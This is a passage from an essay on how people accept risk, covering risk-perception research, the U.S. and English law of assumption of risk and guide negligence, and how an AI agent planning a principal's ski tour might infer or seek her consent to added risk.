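The nine scales help explain why two risks with the same death rate can seem so different. Many of the ratings went together, and in 1978 Fischhoff and his colleagues found that two dimensions accounted for most of the pattern. The first, which they called dread risk, was high for things that might kill many people at once, that were likely to be fatal, and that people feared at a gut level. The second, unknown risk, was high for things that were new, involuntary, slow to take effect and poorly understood.

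In the original study nuclear power was at or near the frightening end of every scale. By 2013 the picture was more mixed. Participants still rated it the most involuntary, least controllable, most dreaded and most probably fatal of the 30 risks, but they thought that scientists understood it fairly well. These are some of the average ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber obtained for it, beside ordinary electricity and skiing:

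| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Skiing | Electric power | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 1.57 | 4.24 | 5.08 |
| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | 5.08 | 4.08 | 2.19 |
| New (1) to old (7) | 6.10 | 5.37 | 3.73 |
| Kills one at a time (1) to many at once (7) | 2.50 | 3.65 | 5.97 |
| Common (1) to dreaded (7) | 2.24 | 2.56 | 5.28 |
| Certain not to be fatal (1) to certain to be fatal (7) | 3.83 | 3.97 | 5.71 |

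Starr judged nuclear plants against the deaths from conventional electricity. But his readers were comparing a familiar risk with one they dreaded and could do little about, and deaths per hour don't measure that difference.

The ratings also suggest that Starr's two groups were less clear-cut than they looked. In 2013 participants placed motor vehicles at 3.04 and commercial aviation at 2.88 on the first scale, nearer the voluntary end, although both were on his involuntary list. The activities that people called involuntary were mostly ones they could not make safer by their own skill or care, and the correlation between involuntariness and control was −0.80. With a correlation this strong, it is hard to tell which property makes a risk less acceptable, and control may explain much of the gap that Starr attributed to choice.

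Starr and Whipple were sympathetic to the view that dread is a mistake that better information would correct, and pointed out that people misjudge small probabilities. In one survey, people's estimates of the annual deaths from various causes spanned a range of about 10,000 to one, while the true range was about a million to one. But they also discussed an example from the physicist Richard Wilson that involves no misjudgment. Small accidents around the world killed about 2 million people a year, or 4 billion over 2,000 years, and society carried on. A single accident that killed 4 billion people, the world's whole population at the time, would be unacceptable even if it happened only once in 2,000 years. The average number of deaths a year is the same, but nobody would be left to recover from the single accident.

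### Whether toleration is approval

People live with many risks they would like reduced. They may have no alternative or not know how large the risk is, as with the ferry passengers at Freetown. Accident records don't distinguish these people from those who are satisfied with the risk, and the League's members showed that dissatisfaction can be common.

In his letter from UCLA, Starr had already given what is probably his best reply, that he was only describing how society had balanced risk and benefit. Such a description is useful even if nobody likes the balance. An engineer who proposes a plant ten times as dangerous as anything the public now tolerates should expect opposition, whatever the public's reasons for tolerating existing risks.

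Starr sometimes went beyond description and used the risks that people already ran as a standard for the risks that others might impose on them. In a 1980 article, he and Whipple sketched a rule for regulators. They could ignore any involuntary risk below the death rate from natural hazards, provided it brought some benefit, and reject any risk above the average death rate from disease. Between the two limits, a greater benefit would justify a greater risk.

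Starr and Whipple did not think such a standard could settle the matter by itself. They wrote that conflict is inherent whenever one group imposes a risk on others, and that applying an analysis to a particular decision requires a social consensus about its costs and benefits. They gave two cases in which the American public chose to keep a risk that regulators had judged too high. Congress repealed a rule requiring seat-belt interlocks, and it acted to prevent a ban on the sweetener saccharin. A rule based on past toleration may therefore be wrong in either direction, and Starr and Whipple left the correction to politics.

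### From one activity to another in the same person

Starr's curves describe a population, but an agent that uses its principal's skiing to infer how much risk she would accept with her savings needs to know whether an individual's willingness to take risks carries over from one activity to another.

Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz proposed a way to think about this in 2002, in work that Fox-Glassman and Weber summarise. Their domain-specific risk-taking framework, known as DOSPERT, distinguishes recreational, financial, social, ethical, and health and safety risks. It describes a person's willingness to do something risky, *X*, as

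RT(*X*) = PB(*X*) − *b* × PR(*X*),

where PB is the benefit she sees in it, PR is the risk she sees in it, and *b* is how heavily she weighs risk against benefit. The number *b* is her risk attitude, and it can stay the same in every domain. Her behaviour may still vary a great deal, because she may see little danger in skiing and a lot in shares, or little benefit in shares.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that she sees a benefit of 8 and a risk of 3 in skiing, and a benefit of 5 and a risk of 6 in buying shares, and that she does whatever scores above zero. If *b* is 1, skiing scores 5 and shares score −1, so she skis but doesn't buy shares. If *b* is 0.5, the scores are 6.5 and 2, and she does both. An observer who sees her ski can rule out extreme caution, because she skis only if *b* is below about 2.7, but can't tell whether she will buy shares, because she does that only if *b* is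 below about 0.83.

The observer in this example also knows how she sees both activities, which an agent usually won't. According to Fox-Glassman and Weber, work by Weber, Blais and Betz found that differences in perceived risk could explain why people take more risks in some domains than in others, and a 2006 study by Yaniv Hanoch, Joseph Johnson and Andreas Wilke pointed to differences in perceived benefit. A record of what someone does in the mountains doesn't show how dangerous or rewarding she thinks the stock market is.

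Some things may still carry over. Starr and Whipple mention evidence from the economist Victor Fuchs that people who discount future money heavily also tend to discount future physical risks heavily. But this evidence concerns patience, and a patient person can be bold or timid. Even the assumption of a constant *b* is open to question. Fox-Glassman and Weber cite a model of choice in which a person's risk attitude changes with the situation, and research showing that some risky decisions are "hot", driven by feeling, while others are "cold" and deliberate. A skier may decide quite differently when following her friends down a steep gully than when reading a pension statement.

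## Injuries on rides and in ball games

Courts usually ask whether someone who chose to go on a ride or play a game accepted the risk of the injury she suffered. This inference is narrower than the one from skiing to buying shares. Under the tort doctrine of assumption of risk, a person who knowingly and voluntarily takes a risk cannot recover damages for the resulting harm.

In the best-known case, James Murphy broke a kneecap on a ride called the Flopper at an amusement park on Coney Island, New York. The fun lay in trying to stay upright on a moving belt that ran up a slope. Murphy's party watched other people fall before joining in. Murphy stepped on after his future wife, felt what he described as a sudden jerk, and fell. A jury found in his favour, but New York's highest court reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial.

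Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929) that there was no good evidence of a fault in the Flopper's belt. Even if the belt had jerked, the worst that could follow was a fall, and people came to the ride to risk falling. Someone who takes part in such a sport, he wrote, accepts its dangers "so far as they are obvious and necessary". Murphy could see the danger of falling, and the ride would have been pointless without it.

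Cardozo would have decided differently if the danger had been hidden, or so serious that riders would assume someone had taken precautions against it. He would also have decided differently if the ride had caused enough accidents to show that it was too dangerous to continue unchanged. The company estimated that 250,000 people a year visited the Flopper, and a nurse at the park remembered treating injuries from it but no broken bones.

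Murphy also testified that he had landed on bare wood where there should have been padding. The jury had decided the case on the supposed jerk, but Cardozo said that the missing padding, if the testimony was true, was a defect that riders could not have known about. A rider who accepts the risk of a fall has therefore not accepted the risk of falling onto bare wood. In *Reinzi v. Tilyou* (1929), another New York case about a ride, the court cited Murphy's case but held that a jury could find the operator negligent, because the horses were safe to ride only if the operator's supports were sound, and riders had to rely on the operator for that.

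The Flopper was rougher than Cardozo's opinion suggests. Kenneth Simons, in *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* (2002), reports that the belt was only sixteen inches wide and moved at ten feet a second, almost seven miles an hour. Cardozo described padded walls on either side, but they were at least six feet away. Murphy could see for himself how fast and narrow the belt was, so most of Cardozo's argument still holds. But walls that far away would not have steadied anyone, which makes the floor padding more important.

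### Forms of the doctrine

American courts distinguish three forms of assumption of risk.

| Form | What it requires | Example on the Flopper | Usual result today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express | A valid agreement that the operator will not be liable | The rider signs a release | No damages |
| Implied, primary | A risk that the operator has no duty to remove | The rider falls while the belt is working normally | No damages |
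| Implied, secondary | A risk that the operator negligently created and the rider knowingly chose to meet | The rider sees the belt running at twice its proper speed and steps on | Full or partial damages in most states, none in others |

The secondary form applies only if the plaintiff actually knew about the danger. The American Law Institute, which summarises American common law, set out this traditional rule in *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 496A* (1965). In its example, a man recklessly sets off fireworks in public. One passer-by knows the danger and comes closer to enjoy the show. Another has not noticed the danger, although a careful person would have. A stray rocket injures both. The passer-by who knew cannot recover damages, but the careless one can.

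The plaintiff must also have taken the risk voluntarily, and courts have disagreed about what that means. A tenant may run into a burning building to save his child from a fire that his landlord's negligence caused. Because he knowingly chooses to face the danger, a strict reading of the doctrine would bar him from recovering damages. Most courts exempt rescuers, and some do so by calling a reasonable rescue involuntary. Simons considers this intellectually dishonest, because the father plainly chose to go in.

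In 1965 the choice of defence seldom mattered, because a plaintiff's own carelessness (contributory negligence) usually barred the whole claim too. Most states have since adopted comparative fault, which divides the loss. If a skater suffers $100,000 of harm and a jury finds her 30 per cent to blame, she receives $70,000.

That change made secondary assumption of risk look odd. Where it survives as a complete defence, a skater who carelessly overlooks dangerous ice may recover part of her loss, while one who notices the ice and skates on with great care recovers nothing. Most states have therefore merged the defence into comparative fault, so people who reasonably took a known risk recover in full and those who took it unreasonably recover in part.

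### Inherent and increased risks

Primary assumption of risk survived comparative fault because it depends on the defendant's duty, not on the plaintiff's blame. Courts ask whether the danger was inherent in the activity, meaning that nobody could remove it without changing the activity. *Extreme Sports and Assumption of Risk* (Horton, 2004) gives the example of basketball, where the competition and rapid movement that make the game worth playing also cause injuries. Organisers and other players have no duty to protect anyone from inherent risks, but they must not increase them.

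The leading authority for both rules is *Knight v. Jewett*, a 1992 California Supreme Court decision. During a game of touch football, the plaintiff asked another player to play less roughly, but he carried on and injured her. She lost her case because the court held that players are liable to each other only for intentional or reckless injuries. Simons explains that courts usually limit liability this way because they fear that lawsuits over mere carelessness would discourage sport.

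An agent could not use *Knight* to show that playing a game amounts to consent to its risks, because the plaintiff had told the other player which risk she did not accept. The ruling shows only how much rough play California's courts will tolerate.

In April 2023, New York's highest court decided two school sports cases together, in which it had to distinguish inherent risks from increased ones. Judge Garcia wrote the majority opinion in *Grady v Chenango Val. Cent. Sch. Dist.* (2023).

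In Secky, the companion case, a high-school basketball player hurt his shoulder in a drill in which players fought for rebounds. His coach had said that the boundary lines would not count and that he would call only major fouls. As the player chased a loose ball towards the folded bleachers beside the court, a teammate collided with him and he fell into them. The court held that the drill had not unreasonably increased the risks inherent in basketball, and dismissed the claim.

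Kevin Grady was playing first base in a baseball practice drill that used two balls at once. One coach hit to the third baseman, who threw to Grady. Another hit to the shortstop, who threw to second base, and the second baseman threw on to a player standing a few feet from Grady. A screen seven feet square separated the two. A stray throw to the other player got past him and the screen, hit Grady in the face and damaged his sight. The court held that a jury should decide whether the drill had created a danger beyond those inherent in baseball.

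| | Secky | Grady |
|---|---|---|
| What the coaches changed | No boundary lines, fewer foul calls | A second ball, thrown to the same part of the field |
| How the injury happened | Collision and a fall into the bleachers | A ball from the other half of the drill |
| Ruling | Claim dismissed | Claim sent to a jury |

The difference is easier to see in Grady's case. Stray throws are part of baseball, but a first baseman in a match has only one ball to watch. Garcia gave less explanation for Secky. Players in ordinary games also run off the court after loose balls, but they have more reason to keep going in a drill without boundary lines. One judge in the court below had thought a jury should decide whether the lack of lines made the drill too dangerous.

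Grady had taken part in the drill before and testified that he thought it unsafe even with the screen. The lower courts treated this as a reason to dismiss his claim, but the highest court left it to a jury to decide whether his awareness of baseball's risks extended to the risks of this drill.

Judge Rivera, who agreed with the result in Grady's case and dissented in Secky's, wanted to abolish what remained of the doctrine of assumption of risk. A New York statute of 1975 provides that assumption of risk "shall not bar recovery" and should only reduce the damages. She also thought the court's earlier decisions were hard to reconcile. In 1997 it let a tennis player sue after he tripped on a torn net that he had known about for more than two years. In 2012 it rejected the claim of a college baseball player who was hit by a line drive in an indoor practice without a protective screen. In a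 case about a 12-year-old who fell while sliding down a school banister, another judge had asked why sliding down a banister had less social value than sliding down a ski slope.

Garcia replied that the court had reaffirmed the doctrine many times and that the legislature had never corrected it. The court keeps the doctrine because, in its view, sport has great social value and the cost of lawsuits might force organisers to stop offering it. Rivera's reading of the statute seems better, but her approach would not remove the distinction between inherent and increased risk, because a jury deciding whether a coach was negligent would still want to know whether he had made the drill needlessly dangerous.

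Simons describes these rules as working wholesale. They rest on what most participants know and accept, so they also bind a newcomer who doesn't know that baseballs fly into the stands. A stadium with thousands of spectators may have no better method, but an agent with one principal does.

### The option that the defendant took away

Simons directs his main argument at the secondary form of the doctrine, in which the defendant has done something wrong and the plaintiff goes ahead anyway. The traditional rule compares two options:

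1. Stay away.
2. Take part and meet the wrongful risk.

But the defendant had a duty to provide another:

3. Take part and meet only a reasonable risk.

Someone who goes ahead with a risky activity shows that she prefers it to not taking part. She may still like a safer version best, one that is unavailable only because the defendant was negligent. Simons would bar her claim on the ground of her preferences only if she prefers the risky version to the safer one. He calls this full preference.

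In *Meistrich v. Casino Arena Attractions* (1959), the operator of a New Jersey skating rink had prepared the ice badly, leaving it too slippery for an average skater. The plaintiff noticed, kept skating and fell. He evidently preferred skating on slippery ice to going home, but he would very likely have preferred good ice to either.

Simons then imagines three skaters who could have good ice if they waited twenty minutes, but who carry on at once and are injured.

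| Skater | Why he doesn't wait | Which ice he would choose if he could have either now | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert | It is his only chance to practise before a competition that day | Good ice | Full, if his decision was reasonable |
| Boris | He wants to get home a little earlier | Good ice | Partial, if his decision was unreasonable |
| Clarence | He enjoys the challenge of slippery ice | Slippery ice | None |

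All three took the same known risk on the same ice. Only Clarence fully preferred it, and only he loses his whole claim. Simons's test concerns what a person wants, so it doesn't matter whether Clarence's taste for slippery ice is sensible.

The same test applies to a Flopper that malfunctions and runs at twice its intended speed. A rider who sees people falling more often than usual and gets on because it looks like even more fun has fully preferred the faster belt. Another rider, who has travelled a long way, would prefer the normal speed but rides anyway because the only alternative is not to ride. Both riders lose under the traditional rule, but only the first loses under Simons's.

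The law professor Stephen Sugarman objected that ordinary rules of causation already give the right answer. He imagined a company that negligently fails to offer a safety cage on its hang gliders. An expert who would have refused the cage cannot claim that its absence caused his injury. Simons agrees about the hang glider but imagines two Flopper rides side by side, one running at normal speed and the other at double speed, and a thrill-seeker who chooses the fast one and falls. The operator's negligence caused this injury, because without it there would have been no fast ride. If the thrill-seeker should still lose his case, the reason must be that he wanted the extra danger.

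Full preference also explains an example from William Prosser, who led the drafting of the 1965 restatement. A pedestrian who carelessly walks into speeding traffic knows the danger, but Prosser denied that the pedestrian consents to the drivers' carelessness: "On the contrary, he is insisting that they shall" take care. Simons points out that this fits his own test much better than the broad rule Prosser supported elsewhere.

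It would be hard to prove what someone would have chosen if a safer option had existed. No court had explicitly adopted the test when Simons wrote, and the drafters of a later restatement worried that a narrow defence would gradually grow back into the old one. Simons calls it a very close question whether courts should adopt the test. He thinks its greatest value may be in showing what is wrong with the broad doctrine, which does not depend on how easily lawyers could prove a preference in court.

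### People who insist

Simons would also bar claims by people who insist on a relationship with the person who endangers them. His example is a stranded motorist who asks a drunk driver for a lift. The motorist doesn't fully prefer the risk, because he would much rather have a sober driver, and taking the lift may even be reasonable if he is stuck on a deserted road in bad weather. Yet most people would probably agree that the driver should not have to compensate him.

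Simons gives two main reasons: the driver was free to refuse, and the motorist both asked for the lift and gained most from it. It may also matter whether the driver had a chance to turn the motorist away. Similarly, if the rink's operator announces that he is closing because the ice is dangerous, and skaters persuade him to stay open, they have accepted the danger.

The operator's position weakens if closing the rink would mean refunding the skaters' tickets, because he then has his own reason to want them on the ice. A colleague of Simons suggested a similar variation in which the drunk driver is a taxi driver earning a fare. Someone who is free to refuse also cannot set whatever terms they like. A doctor, for example, may be free to turn a patient away, but she cannot make treatment conditional on the patient's accepting negligent care.

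### Whether to keep the doctrine

Abolitionists such as Sugarman think other parts of the law can do everything that assumption of risk does. Contract law covers signed releases, rules about duty cover the normal hazards of sport, and comparative fault covers foolish choices. They argue that the separate label only causes confusion. In 1963 the New Jersey Supreme Court recommended dropping the label.

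Another objection is that a person can agree to face a danger without agreeing to pay for the consequences. A skater may accept some chance of a fall caused by bad ice and still expect the rink to pay her hospital bill.

Dorfman (2014), in *Assumption of Risk, After All*, defends the doctrine against both objections. He accepts that it can be described as a rule about duty, but thinks it deserves separate treatment because it respects a person's own judgment about which risks to run. He answers the objection about the hospital bill by arguing that someone who knowingly puts up with another person's carelessness gives up her right to careful treatment, so she has not been wronged and there is nothing to compensate. This reply works only if choosing to face a risk cancels the other person's duty, which the critics deny.

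Dorfman imagines a marathon that the organisers carelessly hold during a heatwave. An Olympic runner knows exactly how dangerous the heat is and runs anyway. If she collapses, he says, she cannot complain, even if her decision to run was sensible. Simons's test would give a different answer if she would have preferred to run on a cooler day.

Dorfman's version is still much narrower than the nineteenth-century doctrine. The person must actually know about the risk, not just have been able to find out about it. Unless she wants the danger for its own sake, she must also choose under fair conditions. Dorfman contrasts the runner with a factory worker in *Lamson v. American Axe & Tool Co.* (1900), who complained to his employer about an unsafe rack of hatchets. The employer told him to use the rack or leave. He stayed, a hatchet fell on him, and the court held that he had assumed the risk. Dorfman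 agrees that the worker made a choice, but thinks that choice could not justify leaving him with the whole loss, because people need to earn a living and he may have had no reasonable alternative.

Simons reaches the same result more directly, since the worker would obviously have preferred a safe rack. Dorfman's account usefully adds to this where someone seems to prefer the riskier option only because she is poor. For example, a worker may fully prefer a dangerous job with a bonus to a safe job without one because she cannot pay her rent.

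### An agent that adds avoidable risk

Suppose a principal asks an AI agent to arrange a ski tour. The route carries a risk of 10 micromorts if she sets off at seven. The agent finds a cheaper train that gets her there at ten, when the sun has softened the snow, which raises the risk to 15 micromorts. (The figures are invented.) Some avalanche risk is inherent in ski touring, but the agent could have avoided the extra 5 micromorts from the later start.

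The agent might reason that she is a keen skier who would rather go late than not at all. Let *b* be what the day in the mountains is worth to her in dollars, *r* what she would pay to avoid one micromort, and *s* what she saves on the ticket. Simons's options are then worth:

1. Stay at home: 0
2. Start late: *b* + *s* − 15*r*
3. Start early: *b* − 10*r*

She prefers a late start to staying at home if *b* + *s* is greater than 15*r*, but she prefers it to an early start only if *s* is greater than 5*r*. The second comparison doesn't include *b*, the value of the day, so her enthusiasm for ski touring cannot show that she would accept the later train. That depends only on the saving and how much she minds the extra risk.

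If she values a statistical life at $2 million, *r* is $2, and a $20 saving outweighs the $10 cost of the extra risk. At $10 million, *r* is $10 and the extra risk costs her $50, so the late start isn't worth the saving. The estimates from Freetown and from American wages are even further apart than these two values. A skier like Clarence, who enjoys danger, would have a negative *r* and might take the later train without any discount, but few people go ski touring because they enjoy the risk of an avalanche.

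Even a correct calculation would only predict what she would say. Simons (2013) notes in *Exploring the Relationship between Consent, Assumption of Risk, and Victim Negligence* that in typical cases of consent, both parties benefit from what they do together, or the defendant justifiably relies on the other person's assent. An agent that never mentioned the earlier train has no assent to rely on.

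She may discover the problem when she arrives, see the soft snow and set off anyway. She is then like the skater who noticed the slippery ice. Her decision shows that she prefers a late tour to a wasted journey, and the agent would be wrong to record it as evidence that she accepts tours with a risk of 15 micromorts.

If the agent instead tells her that the later train adds 5 micromorts and advises against it, and she tells it to book that train anyway, her position is closer to that of the stranded motorist. The comparison is imperfect because the drunk driver was a stranger who could have driven on, while an agent, like a paid guide, has already taken on a job for her. If the agent's maker earns a commission on the ticket, the agent also resembles the taxi driver. But she has now chosen the later train knowing how much risk it adds, and her earlier ski tours could not have shown that she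 would.

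## Guides who lead clients into danger

A guide works for someone who has already chosen a dangerous activity, and keeps deciding how much danger that person will face. Guiding is the closest human job to that of an AI agent planning a ski tour. English courts judge guides under the ordinary law of negligence. In *Climbing accidents*, the barrister White says this requires leaders to take all reasonable steps to minimise the danger to the people in their charge. The client's decision to go climbing does not cancel that duty, and reducing the danger is a large part of what the client pays for.

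### A single ice screw on the Tour Ronde

In July 1990 Gerald Hedley, an art conservation expert, climbed the north face of the Tour Ronde, a peak in the Mont Blanc range, with his friend David Cuthbertson. Hedley was paying Cuthbertson £500 to guide him, and the two took turns to lead, according to *The Breach of Standards of Care*, which calls the resulting lawsuit the leading British case on breach of duty in outdoor activities. Hedley led the early part of the climb and carried his own equipment. Some accounts call him experienced, though The Independent's *Death in the Alps and a son's claim for the father* described him as a novice.

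An ice screw is a metal tube that a climber winds into the ice and attaches to the rope. Screws anchor one climber while the other moves. The leader can also place single screws on the way up, called running belays, to shorten a fall. Cuthbertson was 20 metres above Hedley, with no running belays between them, when the ice gave way under him. A climber in that position falls 20 metres to his partner's level and another 20 below it before the rope pulls tight, and then the partner's anchor takes the whole load. Hedley's anchor was a single screw, which failed, and he died in the fall.

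Cuthbertson and Hedley had put in two screws at every stance until the last one. The Independent's *Daniel's victory for father he never knew* reported Mr Justice Dyson's finding that Cuthbertson could not fix a second screw there because it was blocked with ice. He waited 10 to 15 minutes for Hedley to climb up to him, and then did not ask for Hedley's screws, which would have worked. Dyson held that he had deliberately chosen not to spend the time, and had ignored "elementary and fundamental" practice. Hedley's son, born after the accident, was awarded £150,000.

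Hedley had chosen a dangerous face, and no guide could remove the risks of loose rock and unreliable ice, but the risk from the missing screw could have been avoided. Among the three options Simons sets out, Hedley's choice showed that he preferred the climb to staying in the valley, but not that he preferred one screw to two. He had been climbing with two that morning, which suggested that he preferred two.

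Hedley carried on after reaching the stance, where he could presumably see the single screw, but that is poor evidence that he accepted the risk. The newspaper's reports of the trial mention no discussion of the screw. Hedley had complained of fatigue, and he was following a friend who was also the professional. The court asked what a "reasonably careful and competent" Alpine guide would have done, rather than whether he had consented.

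### Speed as a safety measure

Cuthbertson's reported defence was that hurrying was safer for both of them, so it did not depend on Hedley's consent either. He testified that it was the hottest he had ever known the place, although it was only half past eight in the morning, and that the sun was shining on the summit above them. The Independent's *Climbers in a fix as the mountains melt* explained that ice holds loose rock in place on these faces, and the rock falls as the ice melts. More time on the slope therefore meant more exposure to falling rock, for Cuthbertson as well as Hedley.

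In effect he claimed to be swapping one risk for a smaller one. Let *f* be the chance that the leader falls on the next stretch, *d* the amount by which a second screw reduces the chance that the anchor then fails, *r* the chance per minute that falling rock kills the climbers, and *t* the minutes it takes to place the screw. If a failed anchor means death, the second screw makes the climb safer when

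*f* × *d* > *r* × *t*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the leader has a one in 1,000 chance of falling, the second screw saves the anchor in one fall out of ten, and placing it takes two minutes. The screw then removes 100 micromorts of risk, and leaving it out is safer only if rockfall carries a risk of more than 50 micromorts a minute, which it might on a very hot day. Bad ice also weakens the case for the screw, because it makes *d* smaller. Roger Payne, general secretary of the British Mountaineering Council, said after the ruling that ice can be so poor that screws offer no security at all.

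Dyson held that the time saved was too short to justify the risk, as Arthur (1997) reported in *Warning*, but he did not reject this kind of reasoning. Arthur thought it bizarre for a judge to decide such a thing years later, with no independent witnesses, and predicted that guides would retreat to taking school parties for walks around car parks. Many of Cuthbertson's colleagues agreed with Arthur about the ruling. Cusick (1997) reported in *Climbers \`acquit' colleague* that the professional standards committee of the British Mountain Guides questioned Cuthbertson thoroughly and found him "not at fault".

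The guides were right that speed can protect climbers. It is harder to see why this guide could not have taken a working screw from the man standing beside him, and none of the climbers The Independent quoted after the ruling addressed that point. The rule also seems to have allowed for emergencies, since Case Judgments' *Woodroffe-Hedley v Cuthbertson (1997)* describes two screws as universal practice unless there was an overriding reason to do otherwise.

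Arthur's prediction looks too gloomy given a 2011 case that White describes. White acted for the defendant, the Ministry of Defence. Falling rock had seriously injured an army officer on a training climb in the Bavarian Alps. His leaders had been climbing side by side and were mistaken about where on the mountain they were. The judge found no negligence. The test was whether no reasonable leader would have done the same, so it was not enough that another decision might have been better. The judge also considered that the exercise was meant to challenge the participants, which it could hardly do without some real risk.

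### A faster snowmobile in Lapland

Andrew Cannestra, a neurosurgeon from Florida who owned two McLaren cars, went to Finnish Lapland in 2020 for four days of driving on ice. McLaren had also arranged guided snowmobile rides. Cannestra had ridden jet-skis but never a snowmobile. He lost control on a bend, hit a tree and later sued. High Court judge Ritchie dismissed the claim in July 2025 (*Andrew Cannestra v Mclaren Automotive Events Limited*).

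Cannestra had signed three forms on the day:

- A liability form warned him that snowmobiling was physically demanding, and told him about the €1,000 insurance excess.
- In a driver's declaration he agreed to follow the safety rules and stated that he was voluntarily exposing himself to risk.
- A waiver released McLaren from claims for death or injury while driving "the Car", but expressly kept his right to sue for negligence.

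McLaren pleaded the defence of consent, which English lawyers call *volenti non fit injuria* (no wrong is done to a willing person), but did not pursue it at trial, for reasons Ritchie does not give. The forms would have been weak support for it, since one of them preserved the kind of claim Cannestra was bringing. Courts are also wary of the defence elsewhere in adventure sport. The UIAA, the international climbing federation, notes that it had very limited application in the case of a customer injured at an indoor climbing wall.

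A Canadian case shows how narrowly courts can read waivers. A client signed one for a guided climb of Mount Begbie in June 2021, and a few weeks later he was injured on Mount Rogers with the same guide, without having signed another. TheRockies.Life's *Lawsuit against mountain guides puts waiver signing practices under scrutiny* quotes the judge's ruling that the first waiver did not apply to the second climb. The British Columbia Court of Appeal upheld her decision, according to RMOToday's *Appeal court upholds evidence for civil lawsuit against guide, alpine school, ACMG*. A waiver concerns the right to sue, which is not quite the same as consent to a risk. Still, if a waiver for one climb does not cover the next, a record of past climbs is a much weaker basis for inferring consent.

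Cannestra's guide, Arto Pitkanen, briefed him for about five minutes, then led him for 600 to 700 metres in ECO mode, which makes the throttle more sluggish. The ride took a minute or two and included about a dozen turns. By the time they stopped, Pitkanen had seen that Cannestra was riding confidently and wanted more speed, so he offered it. He switched the snowmobile to Standard mode, told Cannestra it would be more powerful or "sportier", and advised him to take more care. Ritchie found that Cannestra agreed willingly. Cannestra even asked his partner, who was riding more slowly, whether she minded staying behind with the second guide.

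Pitkanen then gradually sped up, reaching 60 kilometres an hour on the longer straights and slowing for corners. Cannestra was 25 degrees into the second of two left-hand bends, a 57-degree turn, when he pressed the throttle by mistake. He later wrote to McLaren's staff that it was "my error and my responsibility". At the trial he blamed the guide for racing out of sight, but Ritchie did not believe him.

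| Alleged breach | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate briefing | No breach | Five minutes was enough for two people, and Pitkanen had explained how to turn left without pressing the throttle |
| Too powerful a machine for a novice | No breach | It was suitable if he started in ECO mode |
| No separate practice area | No breach | The slow first ride was reasonable practice |
| Switching to Standard mode | No breach | Pitkanen gave a warning, built up speed slowly and stayed in sight |
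| Riding too fast and out of sight | No breach | He rode at a safe speed, about 20 metres ahead |
| Not looking back between the two bends | Breach, but it did not cause the accident | Cannestra was following at the guide's pace and riding confidently |

The ruling on the switch was the closest. Experts for both sides agreed on the Finnish standard, under which a guide starts a beginner in ECO mode and may change it only after "a reasonable distance". The guide must first explain what the change means and ask whether the customer agrees. Nobody established what distance was reasonable. Ritchie asked for the experts to be questioned about it, but neither side questioned them. Cannestra's expert thought 600 to 700 metres was too short, but conceded that consent, a warning and some slower riding afterwards would probably be enough. Since Cannestra had to prove his case, the doubt counted against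 him. Ritchie added that the switch made no difference to the accident, because pressing the throttle in the middle of that bend would have sent Cannestra off the track in either mode.

Ritchie treated Cannestra's other activities as relevant, describing him as a "supercar and jet-ski aficionado" when explaining why the guide could offer him more power. This is close to inferring consent from hobbies, but the hobbies played a limited part. Ritchie was not persuaded by a defence expert who counted jet-skiing as experience for snowmobiling, because the two machines are driven and controlled differently. The hobbies made it more believable that Cannestra wanted speed, and he had also said yes to it.

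Cannestra may have agreed to more risk than he faced. Ritchie found that the top speed was probably similar in both modes, and Pitkanen admitted that the difference between the modes was perhaps smaller than he had thought. A guide who overstates a risk still has the client's agreement to the smaller one. If Pitkanen had understated the risk instead, Cannestra's agreement would not have covered the actual risk.

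### A beginner on a steep slope

Asif Ahmed, a lawyer, had cycled on bridleways but never on a mountain-bike trail when he paid £79 for a beginners' course in Surrey in 2012. The judge, Baker (2016), sets out the evidence in *Ahmed v MacLean*. Under the booking terms, participants were to ride within their limits and could walk any part of the course. After about an hour, the instructor, Leon MacLean, stopped the group above a steep slope, demonstrated a descent and let them choose between two routes. Ahmed got into difficulty at the bottom on his first attempt. MacLean advised him to start further back and go faster to be more stable. On his second attempt, Ahmed went over the handlebars, and the injury left him paraplegic.

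MacLean also pleaded consent and a clause excluding liability, but in the end relied on neither defence. The court found his teaching at fault. SAPOE's *The Judgement between Mr Asif Ahmed and Mr Leon Maclean* (2017), a set of notes for outdoor instructors, lists his failures to assess the clients' skill adequately at the start, to fit the tuition to them, and to check whether Ahmed could do what he was being taught.

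MacLean testified that if he saw people perform a skill and they reported no difficulty, he assumed they had mastered it. He also accepted that people in a group are often embarrassed to admit they are struggling. Ahmed's right to walk was therefore less useful than it seemed. He could refuse a slope he knew was too hard, but he had come on the course because he could not yet judge that for himself, and his instructor was telling him to try again with more speed.

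| | Hedley | Cannestra | Ahmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Experienced, but tired | Novice who had managed a dozen turns | Novice who had struggled on his first descent |
| Warning | None reported | More power, so take more care | General advice to walk if in doubt |
| Chance to refuse | None reported | A direct offer | Free to walk, but advised to go faster |
| Purpose of the extra risk | To escape falling rock | The speed he wanted | To stay stable while learning |

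The purpose was respectable in all three cases, and Cuthbertson lost even though his was the most serious. An agent therefore cannot defend an added risk just by showing that it was for the client's benefit.

### Raising the risk in stages

Pitkanen's method would suit an AI agent well. He started with a low setting, watched how the client coped, explained the next step and asked before taking it. An agent planning ski tours could begin with a gentle route, ask how it went, then propose a steeper one and state how many micromorts it would add.

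Pitkanen could look over his shoulder and see a man riding confidently, but an agent may have only its principal's word that the last tour went well. MacLean's evidence is a reason to be wary of relying on that. Before proposing something harder, the agent would do better to ask specific questions, such as whether she fell or had to stop, than to treat a lack of complaints as proof of skill.

Small steps can add up to a large risk. Each time the agent asks her about taking another step, it should tell her how much risk that step adds, what the new total would be, and what level she started from.

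The care that guides owe clients may not depend on payment, so the maker of an assistant may not be exempt just because the assistant is free. BMC and Mountaineering Scotland's *Ethics and Liability in the mountains* discusses an experienced climber whom an Austrian court convicted of manslaughter after a less experienced partner died on the Grossglockner, Austria's highest mountain. The climber was not a paid guide. The judge called the case exceptional, and its implications for British law are unclear. But the two organisations advise experienced climbers to recognise that companions may look to them for leadership and judgement, and to take that responsibility seriously.

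## Brokers whose clients already speculate

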